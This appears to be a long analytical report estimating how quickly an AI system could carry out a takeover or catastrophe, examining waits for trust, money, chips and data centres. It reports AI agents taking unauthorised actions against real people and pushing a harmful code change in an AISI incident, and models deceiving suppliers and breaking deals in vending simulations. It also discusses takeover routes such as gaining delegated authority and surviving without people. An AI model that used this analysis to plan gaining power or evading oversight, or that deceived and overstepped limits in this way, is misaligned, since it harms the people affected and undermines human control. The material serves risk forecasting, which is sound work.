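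Copies of an AI also have to avoid repeating each other's work. They can share code and records without years of training, which makes them easier to coordinate than people, but they also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

None of this sets a permanent limit. An accurate simulator of the factory would let the engineers test many changes at once, and Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to explosive technological progress. It is unclear how quickly the tools for dividing up work will improve compared with how quickly the number of copies will grow. Hardly anyone has studied this, so he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem to see when adding more stops helping.

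### Whether intelligence can find a route with less waiting

All these calculations take the waits as given, but a more intelligent system might choose a different plan with fewer of them. It could also afford to search for one. Looking for a shorter route is worthwhile if

w′ / s < c − c′

where w′ is the working time of the search and c′ is the wait on the new route. At a hundredfold speed, 300 days' worth of searching takes three days, so even a route that saves a week would repay it. Of course, the search achieves nothing if every route has the same wait.

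Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time, and many have to build on earlier ones, so he thinks a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that intelligence cannot reduce. He still expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, because too many things would have to go right the first time.

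By Amdahl's law, biology can speed up tenfold only if the waits that can't be shortened make up at most a tenth of the time it takes now. Amodei's best argument for such a low share is that many discoveries came late because nobody had the idea. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. He also notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks two months would arguably have been enough. But these are examples of unusual success, and discoveries that had to wait for long experiments may be less memorable. Amodei himself calls his tenfold figure a guess.

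Over longer periods, Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* says that Amodei still underestimates this, and asks how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a reasonable doubt about permanent limits, though Amodei treats only a few, such as physical laws, as absolute. It is a weaker argument about any particular date, because a shortcut could take years to find.

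Amodei's list also describes AI that people can trust, which would wait for a clinical trial because the law requires it. He explicitly leaves aside systems that wouldn't wait. A system that ignored the law could skip some waits for permission, but might have to go slowly elsewhere to avoid attention. Causing a catastrophe may also require fewer discoveries than curing cancer.

In a short story from 2021, a programmer asks his AI system how soon they can take over the world. It says at least 15 years, and most of the time goes to waiting. The system expects to replace call centres, advertising, most of the media industry and all of the software industry within a few years. Dominating the media takes five years because people and companies change their habits slowly, and gaining control of most government policy takes another five.

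Developing physical technology is slow too. The system thinks it could make fusion research at most 100 times faster, mainly by removing funding delays, but building and running the experiments would go less than ten times faster. A workable design would take at least two years. For at least ten years, having people build things would be much cheaper than replacing them with robots.

The story's author explored what might follow if a shortage of thinking were not the main constraint, but said they don't believe that assumption. The 15 years are therefore not evidence of how long a real takeover would take. One of the main obstacles in the story is that copies of the system can't coordinate once their understandings of the world diverge, and the author said in the comments that they didn't expect this to be much of a problem in reality. The goal is also far more demanding than in most catastrophe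 scenarios, because lasting control of the world requires governments, factories and supply chains, while killing a very large number of people might not.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects something much faster. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts a new kind of AI that would go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, and possibly within a week. He compares the result to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each of which would do months or years of thinking in a calendar day. That implies they would think about 30 to several hundred times faster than a person.

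Byrnes's main argument is that people who expect slow progress have to name a specific bottleneck that would be slow to remove. It isn't enough to point out that each source of improvement will be used up early. He can't see what the bottleneck would be. He doesn't think it will be training time, for example, because developers would spend a few months making the process faster rather than wait through a year-long run. Asking what would be slow to remove is the right way to test any supposed critical path, but his failure to find a bottleneck is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

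Others have reached different conclusions. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems can become good at solving problems only through slow, costly contact with real ones. The research organisation Forethought looked for strong bottlenecks in the supply of training data and found none that seemed likely to stop AI progress from accelerating. Even if Byrnes is right, his two years cover only the creation of the system, and any plan it then carried out in the world would involve further waiting.

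Critics of such scenarios focus on those later waits, especially logistics. One critic in an online discussion was willing to assume a superintelligent system, but argued that it would still depend on power stations, chip factories and supply chains that people run. The critic argued that electricity grids would fail within days without people, and that any technology that removed the need for supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments.

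Byrnes expects that advanced AI will be able to survive without people almost as soon as it exists. In the discussion he suggested it could obtain money, computers and human help in days or weeks, though he admitted he hadn't thought hard about how. He then described a system that starts with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, and scavenges parts to make more of each. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the system could take as long as it needed to rebuild industry. The critic, who had missed that the solar panel didn't rely on the grid, agreed that given that assumption the system could rebuild, but only slowly and with difficulty.

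Nobody has tested whether two robots could do this, and repairing robots from scrap is much harder than keeping a solar panel running. But a forecast depends more on whether the rebuilding comes before or after the catastrophe. Rebuilding afterwards could take a century without delaying the catastrophe. Rebuilding causes a delay only if the AI system has to be able to survive without people before it acts. A system would have reason to wait until then if its goals depended on its own survival, but otherwise it could skip the wait. The critic thinks the wait could last months or years, while Byrnes thinks it could be very short.

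## Winning people's trust

In most catastrophe scenarios, an AI system needs people's help at some point, whether or not they know what they are helping with. It may need access to an account or a building, authority to spend money or change software without asking each time, or the cooperation of people who can do things it can't. People mostly grant these based on a track record, which takes elapsed time to build because someone has to repeatedly hand over a job, see how it turns out and decide whether to hand over another.

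Suppose an employer wants to be 95% sure that a new assistant makes a serious mistake on fewer than 1% of jobs. The assistant then has to finish about 300 jobs without a serious mistake, because an assistant who failed 1% of the time would manage that only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This takes a month at ten jobs a day and nearly six years at one job a week. Doing each job a hundred times faster saves very little time if the employer decides when the next one comes. Few employers are this strict, and most would want less evidence before granting a small permission than a large one.

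The wait also depends on whose trust the AI system needs. That may be one person, a community or employer with its own procedures, or a whole society still getting used to letting machines act unsupervised.

### One person's trust

The University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018) describes two studies in which Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, estimated how many hours people spend together before they become friends. He first surveyed 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months and were looking for new friends. Each described someone they had met since the move, how much time they had spent together, and whether that person was now an acquaintance, a casual friend, a friend or a close friend. Hall then asked 112 first-year students about two people they had met since arriving at the university two weeks before, and went back to them four and seven weeks later. From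 these studies he estimated that a casual friendship takes 40 to 60 hours, a friendship 80 to 100, and a good friendship more than 200. Hours spent working together counted for less.

How long this takes on the calendar varies a great deal. Two people who meet for four hours a week need almost a year to reach 200 hours. Some of Hall's students spent a third of their waking hours in a month, about 160 hours, with one good friend. At that rate, 200 hours takes less than six weeks. An AI system could be available whenever the other person was free, but thinking faster wouldn't reduce the number of hours needed, because the other person has to spend them too.

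Hall's figures don't show that friendship requires this many hours, because people spend more time with those they already like, and some of the hours may be a result of the friendship. Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship*, a short summary of the research, adds that people who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks. That fits whether time together causes friendship or results from it. People also trust colleagues with keys and passwords without being friends.

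Winning a small favour can take much less time. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an AI system. Of the 32 volunteers, 22 finished. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers also filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

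The volunteers trusted the AI system more than the person overall (p = 0.007), most clearly in emotional trust. The difference in perceived reliability, the part of trust closest to a track record, was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). When asked to install the app, 46% did so for the AI system and 18% for the person.

Those percentages represent ten people and four people. The AI system recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners also had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Still, the result suggests that a person may do a small favour for a stranger after far less contact than a friendship takes, since participants only had to chat for a minimum of an hour and three quarters over the week. The researchers fixed the length in advance, so we can't tell whether one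 day would have been enough or a month would have led to a larger favour.

### Whether persuasion can replace a record

An AI system persuasive enough to get what it needs in one conversation might not have to build a track record. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and the other person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

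The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation.

Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. So speed helps with persuasion, but it hardly shortens the conversation, because when an AI system replies in under a second, nearly all of the time goes to the other person's reading, thinking and typing.

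A persuasive conversation may be enough for a decision that takes effect immediately. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to an AI system than after talking to a professional canvasser. Participants in the policy experiments were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Over 14 minutes, a stranger with no record of honesty was therefore at little disadvantage.

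Lasting authority is harder to get this way. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating. Someone who grants access after one good conversation has months to reconsider, and may see evidence they didn't have at the time.

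The stakes were also very low, and agreeing with a policy is different from giving someone control over something valuable. The persuaders were all strangers to their audience, and the researchers caution that the AI systems' advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Persuasive skill can probably replace a track record for some small, one-time decisions. For larger permissions, it may be more useful for getting an AI system a first chance to prove itself.

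### A community's or an employer's trust

Organisations often grant authority in stages. An unusually detailed example is XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files that is included in many versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan gained control over its releases and later added hidden code that could have let an attacker take over other people's computers. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

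| Date | Event | Days since first contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | The contributor offers a first change | 0 |
| 7 February 2022 | The project's maintainer accepts a change | 101 |
| 30 December 2022 | By now the contributor can change the code directly | 427 |
| 18 March 2023 | The contributor publishes a first release | 505 |
| 23 February 2024 | The contributor adds the harmful code | 847 |
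| 29 March 2024 | The programmer Andres Freund exposes it | 882 |

Winning the maintainer's trust took about 14 months, or 17 if measured to the first release, although people often describe the attack as taking more than two years. Almost a year passed between that release and the harmful code. The contributor may have needed some of that time to prepare, and may simply have chosen to wait for the rest, even though a longer wait leaves more time for someone to notice.

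Faster work might not have shortened the 14 months by much. If the contributor had put in ten hours a week until December 2022, the total would have been 610 hours, which an AI system working a hundred times faster would finish in about six. But the maintainer ran XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby and had already apologised for his slow replies, so he would still have reviewed the contributions at his own pace. He needed help, though, which probably made him more willing to share control than the maintainers of a well-staffed project would have been. This is only one case, and people know about it because Freund caught it.

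Winning trust further along the software supply chain took almost no time. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, added the altered release to its development branch two days after it came out. Debian's developers had relied on XZ Utils for years, and the new release benefited from that history. An AI system that acquired a trusted role could similarly benefit from the time somebody else had already spent earning that trust.

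In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a harmful change into another software project within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing agents on cybersecurity challenges, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed the harmful change and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

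The agent had no track record. In a passage of the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AISI says that the agent created its account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as part of the attempt. All the unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July.

The contrast with XZ Utils suggests that a track record matters, but one refusal can't prove it. The maintainer could also judge the code itself, and might have rejected it even from an old colleague. AISI also says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, or how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

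An AI agent may be able to build a real track record faster than a person can. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun that proposed more than 100 changes to software projects in two weeks. Several projects, including some major ones, accepted its work. According to an article on longform.social, the changes were harmless and passed human review. The article quotes Socket, a security company, which argues that the case shows how quickly an agent can now gain trust.

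That is much faster than the 101 days before XZ Utils accepted its contributor's first change. But gaining the authority to approve changes takes much more trust than getting one accepted, and somebody still has to review each change. If agents make long lists of small contributions common, maintainers may also give those lists less weight and ask for a longer or more demanding record.

An employer can decide to trust an AI agent on behalf of many employees at once. Garner Health, a company with 550 employees, changed the settings of its programming agent for everyone so that it could work without asking for each permission.

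### Society's willingness to delegate

In a note to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most people to be reluctant at first to let AI agents buy things without oversight. They expect small automatic purchases to become normal over the next few years, as the agents become more reliable and people come to trust them. This is a forecast, and people may not hand over other kinds of authority in the same way. Some measurements now exist for programming agents, though most come from Anthropic, which sells one.

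Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. At that rate, it would double about every three and a half months, close to the faster estimates of time-horizon growth. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Users seem to have gradually given the agent more of the freedom it could already handle. But three months of data on one product's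 longest sessions is too little to establish a trend.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would stop asking users to approve each action. Instead, an automated check would block actions it classified as dangerous. In October, the company said that most of its Claude apps would make the same change.

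By then many users were hardly checking. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

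This suggests that people can stop supervising closely within a single session, long before they have good evidence that an agent is safe. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. Even so, an agent gets the same authority whether people approve its request out of habit or confidence.

### Whether a deployed AI system has to earn trust

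This supports the argument that an AI system already in wide use would receive much of the trust it needs without working for it. One company's decision can change what the system may do for many people on the same day. Ordinary use also gives people chances to build trust in the system. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate they would reach Hall's 200 hours in ten weeks, though he found that hours of work count for less.

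Copies of an AI system also share a reputation. The assistant who did ten jobs a day needed a month to complete 300, but a thousand copies working at the same rate would complete them in under an hour. A new model can also benefit from the record of the model it replaces, although that record is weaker evidence of how the new one will behave.

The argument's weakness is that this trust covers only certain things. Claude Code users who approve nearly every individual command still reject 39% of the plans it presents. The automated check tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Permission to edit a company's code doesn't include permission to spend its money or run its laboratories. People can also withdraw permission quickly. AISI stopped all the runs and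 isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert.

People who trust an AI product also don't automatically trust the same system when it acts under another name. Mythos 5 came from a well-known company, and AISI had given it broad freedom inside the test, but the maintainer on GitHub saw only a stranger with a new account.

If a scenario relies only on access that an AI system already has, the remaining wait for trust may be close to zero. If it requires authority that nobody has delegated, or a role in an organisation that doesn't know the system, the 14 months at XZ Utils are a more useful comparison, though one case can't show how long it usually takes. The balance between these two kinds of scenario will change as people delegate more kinds of work, which they may do for convenience long before any AI system has earned their trust.

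## Accumulating money

An AI system that people trust may still need money, for example to hire staff or rent computers. Someone who starts with a small sum and reinvests the gains can treat money as a growth process. If the sum doubles in a period d, growing from a starting sum S to a final sum F takes

d × log₂(F / S)

This is the formula used earlier to convert a gap in time horizons into a date, with money in place of task length. Going from $10,000 to $1 billion is a 100,000-fold increase, or 16.6 doublings.

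| Starting sum | Doublings to $1 billion | Doubling every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 16.6 | 4.2 years | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |
| $1 million | 10.0 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |
| $100 million | 3.3 | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

Halving the doubling period halves the whole wait. Starting with a hundred times as much money saves 6.6 doublings, whatever the final sum.

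### What skill can change

Suppose a merchant spends all her money on stock, sells everything, and has 20% more money after 30 days. If she keeps reinvesting it all, her money doubles in c × ln 2 / ln(1 + g) days, where g is her profit per cycle and c is the length of a cycle in days. In this example, it doubles in 114 days. If she chose better goods and prices and made 40% per cycle, it would double in 62 days.

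Working faster would help much less. If choosing the stock takes her 10 hours in each 30-day cycle, doing it instantly would shorten the doubling period by less than two days. For the rest of the cycle she waits for suppliers to deliver, customers to arrive and payments to reach her account.

A skilled merchant can also start with more money, for instance by persuading someone to lend it to her. But she will eventually have more than she can usefully spend on stock, because only so many people will buy her goods at a profitable price. From then on, her money stops doubling and grows by roughly the same amount each month.

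### Could an AI system earn 2% a day?

In the 2021 story, an AI system expects to need at least 15 years to take over the world. One reader thought the story underrated the stock market as a way to make money, and suggested that a capable AI could combine information from many sources, anticipate other traders' moves, and perhaps make 2% a day.

A return of 2% a day multiplies a sum 147-fold over a year of 252 trading days. The money doubles every 35 trading days, and $10,000 becomes $1 billion in about 581 trading days, or two years and four months. If the AI had to wait an extra day for each sale to settle before it could reinvest, and so made 2% every two days, it would need twice as long, or 1,163 trading days.

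Nobody could sustain this growth for long. After five years, the original $10,000 would be about $690 trillion, more than the combined wealth of all the world's households.

The story's author agreed that an AI could probably make such returns with a small account, but expected them to be much harder to make with a large one. Another commenter explained this with the example of an AI that correctly predicts a $10 share will soon be worth $20. Only a limited number of shares are for sale below $20, and buying them pushes the price up. A trader with more money therefore makes a smaller percentage gain, which is why successful hedge funds find it hard to keep growing at the same rate.

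The counter-argument was that an AI could look for many small opportunities instead of putting more money into one. A hedge fund can't simply double its brainpower, but an AI could run more copies of itself and find more underpriced shares. The commenter who had raised the problem partly agreed, but replied that most price movements are random and that doubling the intelligence wouldn't double the returns.

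The time an AI needs to accumulate money depends heavily on how much it can invest at a high return. In a simple model, the AI makes 2% a day on its first $10 million and nothing on any money above that. It reaches $10 million in 349 trading days, but then earns only $200,000 a day, so it needs 21 years in total to reach $1 billion. If it could find ten times as many opportunities, the limit would rise to $100 million and the total would fall to 3.6 years.

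Nobody in the discussion had evidence for the 2% or for where the limit would be. Copies of the same AI might also keep finding the same opportunities, and rival traders would have their own AI systems.

### Simulated businesses

Better evidence comes from tests in which AI agents run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, founders of the AI safety company Andon Labs, had agents run a simulated vending machine. They noted that the ability to acquire capital has both useful and dangerous applications. According to The Decoder, some early agents failed because they misread delivery schedules or believed an order had arrived when it hadn't.

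Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

In a competitive version of the vending test, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It did so partly by deceiving suppliers and breaking agreements with its rivals. Those rivals were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Honest behaviour may reduce earnings in this test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026)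 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave AI agents $1 million to run a simulated software company for 500 days. Costs often arrive weeks before the revenue they produce, research projects take days to weeks, and large customers take time to reply to offers. Of the 16 models tested, only three finished any attempt with more than the initial $1 million. Claude Fable 5 had the best run, with $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in one of its three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice.

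The newest of these tests, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), had each agent manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It based customer demand on real sales records. Orders take three days to arrive, and staff can refill machines only on working days, for 35 yuan per machine visited. All 15 runs made money. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,350 yuan, while the other four models averaged between 91,520 and 148,430.

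| Test | AI result | Average doubling period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16-fold in a year | 91 days | 52 days (estimate for a strong human strategy) |
| *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5, best run | 12.6-fold in 500 days | 137 days | 126 days (simple program) |
| *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol, average | 7.7-fold in 180 days | 61 days | 75 days (simple program) |

The simple programs follow fixed rules and use no language model. The program in *CEO-Bench* beat every AI model, and the one in *AutoVend* beat four out of five. Current agents could therefore gain a lot just by making better business decisions. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a company in their simulation could end with as much as $2.2 billion, which would mean doubling its money every 45 days.

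These doubling periods cannot be extended far into the future, because each of the 20 machines holds at most 200 items and there is soon little left to invest in. If growth continued at GPT-6.1 Sol's average pace, 40,000 yuan would become a billion in under two and a half years. If the business instead added its average of about 1,500 yuan each day, reaching a billion would take about 1,800 years. Shi and colleagues found that daily asset growth was lower late in the simulation than early on in 13 of the 15 runs. The owner of a real business could buy more machines, but would have to find places for them and wait for customers there too.

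The simulations also remove the waiting. In *AutoVend*, the next day begins as soon as the agent signals that it has finished the current one. A real business would still take 180 days, however quickly the agent made its decisions.

### Real shops

AI agents have done worse in real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling metal cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that Claude had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

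A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent got software for tracking customers and stock, and could always see what it had paid for an item. Anthropic (2025) reported that December that weeks with a loss had become rare by the end of the phase. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic.

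The agent still needed a lot of help from people, who delivered the goods, filled the shelves and rescued it from bad deals. It was about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. The amounts of money were also small. Andon Labs, which ran the project with Anthropic, had seven real vending machines by August 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at just over $14,000, before costs.

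In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, games and candles. An AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna started with $100,000 and forecast a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

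After five months, Luna's shop had about $60,000 left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and says the AI cost about the same. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. The rent alone is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, so the shop would have lost money even if the AI and the goods had been free.

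Luna's mistakes caused some of the losses. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that it priced a $25 book at $48 and once failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days. But the shop also had few customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a journalist who spoke to an employee about an hour into his shift, when two people had come in and neither had bought anything. Luna works around the clock, but that doesn't make customers come any sooner, although more appealing goods might.

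These trials are a poor guide to what a more capable AI could earn. Andon Labs chose a business with high fixed costs because it wanted to see how an AI manages people. An AI trying to make money would probably choose a different business, such as selling software or its own labour.

### Selling work by the hour

An AI with a longer time horizon won't necessarily earn more by selling its labour, because being able to do longer tasks may not enable it to do better-paid jobs. METR noted that for the freelance programming jobs mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, a job's price didn't predict whether an AI system would succeed.

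A forecaster can't assume that an AI earns twice as much when its time horizon doubles, because it might be able to do some well-paid jobs and still fail at some low-paid ones. Its income also depends on how many clients offer work, how soon they approve the result, and how far prices fall when many copies of an AI compete for the same jobs.

### Anthropic's revenue

The fastest large-scale legal growth has come from selling AI. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. That is 5.6 doublings in about 16 months, or roughly one every three months.

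The run rate overstates the money that came in. If growth was steady, Anthropic's total revenue over those 16 months was about $16 billion, and much of that went to costs. The company also needed far more capital than a small shop could raise. It announced investment rounds of $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. Its staff grew into the thousands, and in October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity due in 2026.

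Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it had spent about four years developing its models and finding customers before this period began. An AI system starting with $10,000 would not necessarily double its money every three months from the first day. Even if it did, it would need more than four years to reach $1 billion.

Anthropic's growth shows that a company can gain customers very quickly when its product is useful and sold online. A more capable AI might have a better product to sell, but it would need enough computing power to serve its customers, and it would have to compete with companies that already have computing power and customers.

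### Money the operator already has

An AI system may not have to earn anything. If its operator has enough money and lets the AI spend it, S is at least as large as F, and the wait for growth is zero. Luna had a credit card and $100,000 before the shop made its first sale. A large company's AI agents could have access to far more, and they might not need any cash of their own if the company already pays for the computers and staff they use.

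The wait then depends on whether people trust the agent and approve its payments. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic deliberately gave the agent no way to make payments, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Luna can use the shop's bank account, but Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). An owner can also see unusual payments in the accounts.

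More businesses may soon give AI agents this kind of access. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phones and banking. It is still a research preview with a waiting list. An AI could also borrow money, and Luna has already applied for a loan. A loan can replace years of growth, but the AI has to wait for the lender's decision, and the lender will probably want to see a record of profits first.

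A forecast therefore needs to specify how much money a scenario requires and who has it at the start. If the AI can use a budget that already covers the cost, adding several years for growth would make the completion date too late. If it has to turn $10,000 into $1 billion by itself, this would take longer than the 28 months in which the faster trend reaches a 2,000-hour time horizon, even with a doubling period as short as Anthropic's.

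## Acquiring chips, power and robots

An AI system with plenty of money may still have to wait for what it buys. If its operator has spare computers, or a cloud company has some for rent, another copy of the system can be running within minutes. New hardware takes weeks or months to arrive. If nobody has enough computing power to sell, someone has to build a data centre and find electricity for it, which takes years. A workforce of robots that could replace people might take decades.

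An AI system that acts only through software and persuasion may need nothing beyond the computers it already uses. If it has to run far more copies of itself or train a larger successor, it may need new chips and perhaps a new data centre. It needs millions of robots only if it has to do without human workers.

### Using computers that already exist

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. One gigawatt is enough to power around a million American homes. The data centres' average power use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

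Some of the remainder can't be rented because it is out of service, and customers have already reserved much of the rest. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports an investor's view that companies increasingly secure computing power in advance, and that three-year commitments are the better way to get it. An AI system whose operator has such a commitment doesn't have to wait, but a new customer might find nothing available.

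AI systems could also fit more copies of themselves onto their existing hardware by making smaller versions or writing more efficient code, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, pointed out in January 2026. She expects such improvements to run out eventually.

### Ordering chips

In November 2026, new orders for Nvidia's B300, a processor for AI data centres, took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*. The GB300, which combines the processor with a second type of chip, took 14 to 26 weeks. Existing orders still arrived as normal, so an AI system that took over a company's order would have a shorter wait. Small buyers in India told Kawale and Srivastav that they wait three to four months for a processor, and that a whole engineering team can lose a quarter of a year this way.

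Delivery time includes both making the product and queuing behind other customers. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory, delivery took 19 weeks in early November, compared with about eight when supply and demand are in balance, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in ASCII.jp's *メモリ不足まだ続く DRAM納期短縮も、供給は「非常に逼迫」* (2026). The shortage therefore added about 11 weeks.

The memory shortage may continue for years. Samsung has warned that memory could be scarce until 2028, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*, and Reuters reported in August that SK Hynix, another large memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Circuit boards are scarce too. A director at the chip company Broadcom said in April that delivery times had risen from six weeks to six months. One supplier has since mentioned 30 months for some orders, though this is an extreme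 case. A server needs all its parts, so it can't start work until the last one arrives.

A buyer can sometimes avoid a queue by paying more or taking over an order that somebody else no longer wants. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences to deliver certain advanced chips to several countries. Nvidia then asked its manufacturing partners to pause deliveries of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Chen's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Deliveries to Four Southeast Asian Countries*, which cites the Financial Times. Sellers began looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s. Customers in those four countries now have to wait indefinitely for permission, while a buyer elsewhere might get the same chips without months of queuing.

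### Building a data centre

The largest AI data centres took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a capacity of one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The shortest time was xAI's own figure of 12 months for Colossus 2 in Memphis. In late November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of, with 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment alone.

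Construction of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, began in the second quarter of 2024. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass one gigawatt in July 2026. But *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle, which owns the hardware, had delivered only six of the eight buildings by September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. On that estimate, the whole site took about two and a half years.

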